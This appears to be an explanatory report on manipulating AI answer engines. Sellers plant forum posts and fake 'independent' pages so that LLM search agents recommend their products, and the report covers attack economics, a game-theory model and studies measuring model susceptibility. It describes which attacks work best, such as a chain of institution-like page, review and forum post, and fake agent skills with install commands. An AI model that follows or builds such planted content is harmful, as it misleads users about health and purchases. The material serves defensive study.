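Suppose the person with sore knees asks for the best joint supplement. The engine answers that users report better results from a plant-extract capsule than from glucosamine, and it cites only a Reddit thread. The table shows one way to check this invented answer, with estimated times for someone who has done it before.

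| What the user does | What the user finds | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the thread and searches it for the product's name | A four-year-old thread with 180 comments, one of which, added six weeks ago, recommends the capsule | 1 |
| Opens the commenter's profile | Nine comments in all, five of them recommending the same capsule in different forums | 1 |
| Searches the web for the product's name and skips the maker's own site | Shops and reprinted press releases, but no independent test | 3 |
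| Searches for the active ingredient with the words "systematic review" | A review of a few short, small trials with mixed results | 4 |
| Searches for the ingredient together with the blood thinner the user takes | A hospital page that warns of a possible interaction and advises asking a pharmacist | 2 |

After one minute, the user knows that "users report" means one person, which is already a reason to disregard the recommendation. The profile is further reason for suspicion but not proof, because a happy customer might also post five times, and a paid account might have years of ordinary comments. Some profiles also hide their history.

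The last two searches matter most because the user wants to know whether the capsule is likely to help and whether it is safe. After 11 minutes, the user can conclude that there is no good evidence that this capsule works better than glucosamine, that its ingredient may or may not help, and that they should talk to a pharmacist before taking it. The user still doesn't know whether anybody paid for the comment, but doesn't need to know that to decide what to do.

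A user with only five minutes could open the forum thread and then go straight to the systematic review. Rewording the question and asking the engine again would be quicker but less informative, because reworded questions often lead to the same thread.

Few people will spend 11 minutes checking an answer they read in 20 seconds, and that answer had only one source. The overviews in Agnoli and colleagues' health study cited an average of 8.5 sources when they cited any. Checking them all at 11 minutes each would take about an hour and a half. A practical user checks only the claim that would change what they buy, swallow or share.

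### Which questions a lay user can settle

Lay users can check some answers against an authoritative record in a minute or two. For example, they can look up a medicine's approved dose, the date of an election, the text of a law or whether a company is registered. It is safer to go directly to the official site, because the engine may have cited a copy. Users can usually also find out whether a cited page supports a claim, who publishes the page, and whether anyone else has reported the same event.

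Users can check a medical answer against a recent systematic review if one exists and has a clear conclusion. Without one, a lay user can hardly tell whether an answer has left out six of eight trials. Finding the missing trials requires knowing where researchers register and publish them, and weighing them takes training. A user in that position would do better to ask a doctor or pharmacist than to keep searching.

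An answer to "Which product is best?" is even harder to check, because there may be no correct answer and the sites that rank products often earn commission on them. A user can rule out products with no independent evidence, or look for a tester that buys its own samples, but can't establish that an engine's first choice should rank above its second.

With breaking news, even a careful search may find only the account of the side that published first. A user who doesn't need to act at once can wait a day and ask again.

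## Do manipulators or answer engines have the advantage?

Waiting a day helps a user only if answer engines drop planted claims faster than manipulators publish new ones. Researchers and search companies disagree about whether the engines can do this.

### Structural weakness, continuing contest or exaggerated threat

Zhang and colleagues, who attacked the deep-research agents, call the weakness structural. An engine is useful partly because it reads what ordinary people post, and anyone who can post an honest experience can also post a false one. Blocking pages that anyone can post to also removes the honest posts, and further searches often return the same threads. The problem extends beyond the three agents they attacked. They cite Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that outsiders could easily change 7–30% of the sources that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash cited. Moderators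 can't catch everything. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, and the hoax went unnoticed for over a decade.

Google sees the manipulation of AI answers as a continuing contest, much like the one over web spam. Schwartz's *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (2026) quotes Mueller, Google's search advocate, as saying in October 2026 that "none of this is new". In Mueller's account, somebody finds a trick and writes about it, everyone copies it, and it becomes easy to recognise. A trick therefore does limited damage while few people use it, and leaves a pattern once vendors sell it widely. Google (2023) also reported that more than 99% of visits from its search engine were free of spam in 2022, although spammers had been trying to beat it for over two decades. By that standard, an engine succeeds if it keeps most manipulation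 away from users, even if some always gets through.

Others think the danger is overstated. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, the study of Kremlin claims in which 5% of responses supported a falsehood, argues that a user sees one only after asking a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and only if the chatbot's safeguards then fail. Exaggerating the threat is also harmful, because propagandists use inflated estimates of their influence to justify their budgets, and alarm about disinformation can make people distrust reliable news.

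Martinez is similarly sceptical about marketing. The survey found very few studies that measured visits or sales. In one of them, Watanabe and Nakayashiki optimised some pages of a website and estimated that this multiplied visits from ChatGPT by 1.82, though a cautious check could not rule out chance. Visits from ChatGPT to the site rose to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to the pages they had left alone also rose, to 3.5 times, because more people were using ChatGPT. Their estimate accounts for that growth.

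These views could all be largely right because they partly address different questions. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a planted claim can get into an answer, Google asks how much manipulation reaches users overall, and the sceptics ask whether manipulation changes what people believe or buy. It therefore helps to ask when manipulation is worth the money.

### When an attack pays

A commercial attack pays if:

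people asking × chance of mention × chance of acting × profit per sale > cost

The chance of mention here means the extra chance that the attack creates, so this part of the benefit is zero for a product that engines would have named anyway.

Suppose 10,000 people ask about joint supplements in a month, the attack puts the product into 30% of the answers, 1% of the people who see it buy it, and each sale earns $5. These figures are invented. The attack would then earn 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.01 × $5 = $150, more than ten times the $14 that the Fudan researchers paid for 13 posts.

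The table changes one thing at a time. The sizes of the changes are also invented, except in the second row, which cuts mentions by the same proportion as GEO Defender cut citations of rewritten pages.

| Change | Income | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 | $14 | $136 profit |
| Better ranking cuts mentions from 30% to 3.7% | $18.50 | $14 | $4.50 profit |
| Users check more, so 0.5% buy instead of 1% | $75 | $14 | $61 profit |
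| The attack needs ten times as many posts | $150 | $140 | $10 profit |
| The posts and all copies disappear after one day | $5 | $14 | $9 loss |
| The seller has a 1% chance of a $20,000 fine | $150 | $214 | $64 loss |

Halving any of the four factors on the left of the condition halves the attacker's income, so a defence's effect depends on how far it can reduce each one. An 88% cut in mentions still leaves the attacker a small profit because the attack is so cheap. Combined with the tenfold increase in posts, however, the same cut produces a loss of more than $120. Removing posts quickly works well because fewer people see the claim, but the engine has to delete its stored copies too. If the claim stayed in answers for five days, as it might at an engine that keeps citing deleted posts, the attack would earn $25 and pay for itself.

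The fine has the largest effect in the table, but only on sellers a regulator can find. More careful checking by users deters sellers much less, although it may still protect the users who do it.

The assumed 30% is close to the 28.8% of answers that repeated a made-up detail in the second Fudan test, where nearly every topic was invented and had no competing pages. In the first test, the rate for the invented keyboard was only about 1% over the whole week. At that rate, the attack in the example would earn about $5, less than it cost. This supports the sceptics, at least for cheap products in crowded markets.

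Profit per sale varies far more than the other factors, and the engine's owner can't control it. If a hair transplant clinic earns $1,000 from each new patient, it can earn the same $150 when only 50 people ask the question it targets. Obscure questions can therefore be worth manipulating, and they are also the easiest to manipulate. A vendor can plant claims targeting hundreds of them and profit from the few that work.

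The condition fits governments badly, because they can keep up a campaign at a loss for as long as officials believe it works.

Defending an engine also takes work. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* that an attacker publishes a few coordinated pages once, while an engine has to check sources and their independence for every question. Screening every page can increase an agent's model calls by up to 61%. But once an engine has identified an account that posts for many clients, it can save that finding and ignore the account's other posts for every question, which greatly reduces the work per attack.

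### Would rival sellers hold back?

In the experiments for *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, each seller gained by attacking, but all of them lost when everyone attacked. In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, Hu (2025) asks whether sellers might learn not to attack if they face this choice repeatedly.

In the model, two sellers with interchangeable products split a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, the seller who made it takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers get worse, users lose trust, and the market shrinks to a fraction β of its normal value. The example below assumes p = 0.5, c = 0.05 and β = 0.4.

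| What happens | A seller's payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain (R) | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Only this seller attacks (T) | (1 + p)/2 − c | 0.70 |
| Only the rival attacks (S) | (1 − p)/2 | 0.25 |
| Both attack (P) | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c | 0.375 |

(Hu writes Q for the last payoff. P, for punishment, is the usual letter.)

In a single period, a seller does better by attacking, whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't attack, the seller gets 0.70 by attacking and 0.50 by not attacking. If the rival does attack, the seller gets 0.375 by attacking and 0.25 by not attacking. Both sellers therefore attack and get 0.375 each, although each would get 0.50 if neither attacked.

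Now suppose that each seller refrains until the other attacks, then attacks forever. A seller who attacks earns T once and P in every later period, instead of R every time. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar earned next period. Refraining is at least as good if:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the example, the threshold is 0.20 ÷ 0.325, or about 0.62, so the sellers can sustain restraint if a dollar next period is worth at least 62 cents to them now. If the rival retaliates only once and then forgives, the threshold rises to 0.80.

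A defence that stops only some attacks can make sellers more likely to attack. Sellers refrain if their discount factor, the weight they give to future profits, is above a threshold. When attacks succeed 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.58, because retaliation would do so much damage. Reducing the success rate to 50% raises the threshold to 0.62, but reducing it to 30% lowers the threshold to 0.56. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.60 would therefore refrain at 90%, attack at 50% and refrain again at 30%.

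Hu also describes "futile defense" regions, where capping the success rate of attacks has no effect because the cap is above the rate a seller would choose anyway. In Hu's example, with a discount factor of 0.60, the best success rate for an attacker is about 56%, so a cap of 60% would not reduce the temptation to attack. Hu therefore recommends raising the cost of attacks and adding penalties, as well as making attacks less likely to succeed.

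Partial defences still help users because, where sellers are already attacking, a lower success rate for those attacks means fewer distorted answers.

The model probably overstates how easy restraint is. If a period is a month, an established company would value a dollar next month at almost a dollar today, far above any of these thresholds. The model would then predict widespread restraint, which is hard to reconcile with the trade in planted posts.

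One likely reason is that each seller in the model can see whether the other attacked. Real sellers see only answers, citations and traffic, and Hu acknowledges that such uncertain signals make restraint harder. Most markets also have more than two sellers. With ten, a lone attacker can go from a tenth of the market to all of it, and the immediate gain in the example rises from 0.20 to 0.40. New sellers can also attack and disappear before anyone retaliates.

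The model leaves out the engine's owner, who can change the defence or punish an attacker, and users, who can check an answer or switch engines. It also treats the products as interchangeable, so it can't represent the harm when a worse supplement replaces a better one. The cost is uncertain too, with Hu's rough calibration ranging from 0.015% to 45% of a market's profit in one period.

### What the fight against web spam can teach

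Because Google's early ranking method counted links as recommendations, sellers bought them and built networks of sites that linked to each other. Companies called content farms paid writers small sums for huge numbers of shallow articles that matched popular searches. Google responded in 2011 with Panda, a ranking change that demoted sites full of shallow content, and in 2012 with Penguin, which demoted sites with manipulated links. From 2016 Penguin mostly ignored bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to.

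Neither kind of spam disappeared, but Google kept getting better at finding it. A December 2022 update detected 50 times as much link spam as one in July 2021, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *SpamBrain Flexes In Google's 2022 Web Spam Report* (2023). Such figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from Google and because detected spam can also increase when there is more spam to find. The 99% figure counts visits, which come mostly from popular searches, so results for a rare question about a peptide could be much worse without noticeably changing it.

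Some of the old defences should still work. Answer engines can ignore planted mentions, as Penguin came to ignore bad links. Ignoring them removes the reward, whereas penalising them would let a seller sabotage a competitor by planting praise for it. Spam filters also protect answer engines that use search results, although Li and colleagues note that text aimed at the answering model can get past them.

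Secrecy probably protects against manipulation less than it did. Search companies hide their ranking rules so that spammers have to guess, but a manipulator can develop a technique on one AI model and use it on another. Instructions that Pfrommer and colleagues had tuned for GPT-4 Turbo also worked on a Perplexity model.

Penalties and reputation scores are harder to apply when the planted text is on someone else's reputable site. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) uses the Cornell experiments to make this point about Google's new spam policy.

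Manipulators also benefit because a planted claim may be the only recommendation in a generated answer, whereas a spam page used to compete with nine other links.

The falling price of text also favours manipulators. Content farms had to pay writers, and the cheapest articles were often badly written, which helped filters detect them. A language model can write forty fluent supplement articles in different styles for very little money.

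The third difference, which favours the engine, is that a language model can read a page, check whether other sources report the same event, and look for evidence against the claim. Older ranking systems relied heavily on indirect signs of quality, such as links. In the NPR test, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines when asked about propaganda. Google's comparison with web spam may therefore be too pessimistic on well-covered subjects, if models are good at judging what they read.

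### Do stronger models resist planted claims better?

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with 44 questions about health, money, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top search results with planted pages that promoted a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended that product or service. The table compares a smaller or cheaper model with a stronger one from the same developer.

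| Developer | Smaller or cheaper model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-nano: 6.4% | GPT-5.4-mini: 0.8% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash: 20.1% | V4-Pro: 9.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 25.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 21.2% |

Each developer's stronger model did better than its weaker one, but the developer mattered more. OpenAI's nano model, the smaller of its two, resisted planted pages far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash had the worst result, at 31.4%. Chen and colleagues warn that if cheaper models resist manipulation less well, "pricing tiers effectively become safety tiers", and users may not know which kind of model answered them.

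These success rates assume that the search returns a planted page, so they would be lower on the live web. Models are much better at rejecting hidden instructions than at recognising fake evidence. Hidden instructions worked in only 0.3% of cases on average, while a single page posing as an institution worked in 14.2%, and several apparently independent pages that agreed with each other worked in 24.8%. The most effective attack, which used an authoritative-looking page, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both, worked in 37.2%.

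In a further test with Gemini 3 Flash, repeating the same source made little difference to the manipulation's success rate, but adding different sources raised it from 39% with one planted page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Moving the planted pages up or down the list had no clear effect. This suggests that engines should check more carefully whether sources are independent, because manipulators can invent several sources almost as easily as one.

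Good scores can also hide weaknesses. The GPT models searched little and seemed to rely mostly on what they already knew. Chen and colleagues then asked for add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, a newer software agent that models would know less about. GPT-5.4-mini recommended a fake skill in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none, but it also gave no useful answer to any of the same ten questions when the search results were clean, and in eight of those cases it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills. On a wider set of 18 cases, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fake skills and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

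Other tests find that models' resistance to manipulation has improved from a low starting point. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026), poisoned content moved newer models away from the right answer 42.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.4% for an earlier group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 26.3%. But it still entered 58% of the traps that the researchers set in the paths agents follow between pages, so resistance to one kind of attack didn't guarantee resistance to another.

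*The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes an experiment in which models searched a small artificial web of thousands of truthful articles to answer questions. Adding a single false article at the top of the search results drastically affected their answers.

| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
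| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |

GPT-5 still gave the most correct answers, but its accuracy also fell by the most percentage points. The models could run unlimited searches, and people using the same search tool were able to find the truth. The test is hard because the models' training couldn't help them with events in an invented world, but a product launched last week poses a similar problem.

False sources can also mislead a model on questions it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), when every retrieved text was false, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 abandoned previously correct answers in about 56–57% of cases.

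*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on false news claims with invented supporting evidence. A language model drafted the evidence, a second looked for weaknesses, and a third rewrote it to remove them. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's belief score rose from 1.94 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5 after three rounds of rewriting. The much older GPT-3.5 went from 2.39 to 4.07, so years of progress had made little difference to the final score. The models received only the claim and the false evidence, and could not search for better sources.

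In the same study, the evidence moved a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters less than one with 32 billion. The larger model went from 2.56 to 3.85, and the smaller one from 1.90 to 3.69. The larger model ended slightly higher because it started much higher, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are more gullible.

Stronger models also help attackers. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) reports that a web agent completed 74.9% of its tasks without interference, 48.1% when injections were written by models trained for the study, and 23.0% when they were written by Kimi-K3, a leading general-purpose model. Defensive training raised the last figure only to 30.7%. The study measured disrupted tasks, not biased recommendations, but a supplement seller could use the same kind of model to test and rewrite planted pages.

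Better models have helped the engines on balance, but mostly where developers have trained the models to be suspicious and good evidence is available. The engines probably have the advantage on well-covered factual questions, but manipulators have it on new or obscure ones, especially when a single sale is worth a lot, the engine uses a cheap model, and nobody can trace the seller.

### What to watch for

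All the models in these tests came out before the end of 2026, so the advantage may already have shifted. The most useful evidence would come from repeating the same live test every few months with new invented claims, both on subjects with little existing coverage and on subjects with a lot.

Zhang and colleagues' view would gain support if manipulators' success rates stayed high despite better models, or if they fell only when engines stopped reading forums and gave worse answers as a result. It would lose support if an engine kept citing Reddit for cancellation advice but reliably left out the planted comments.

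If Google is right, each new trick should work for a while and then fail, and later tricks should fail sooner. Vendors should also have to raise their prices as they replace accounts and publish more posts. If prices stayed near $14 while the posts kept working, that would be evidence against Google's view.

The sceptics' case depends most on evidence that nobody has yet collected at scale. A company could give some users answers based on all the retrieved pages and give others answers that leave out pages suspected of being planted, then compare what the two groups clicked, bought or believed. Little difference would suggest that researchers have overestimated the harm, but a large difference on questions about medicines or savings would be serious even if few people asked them.
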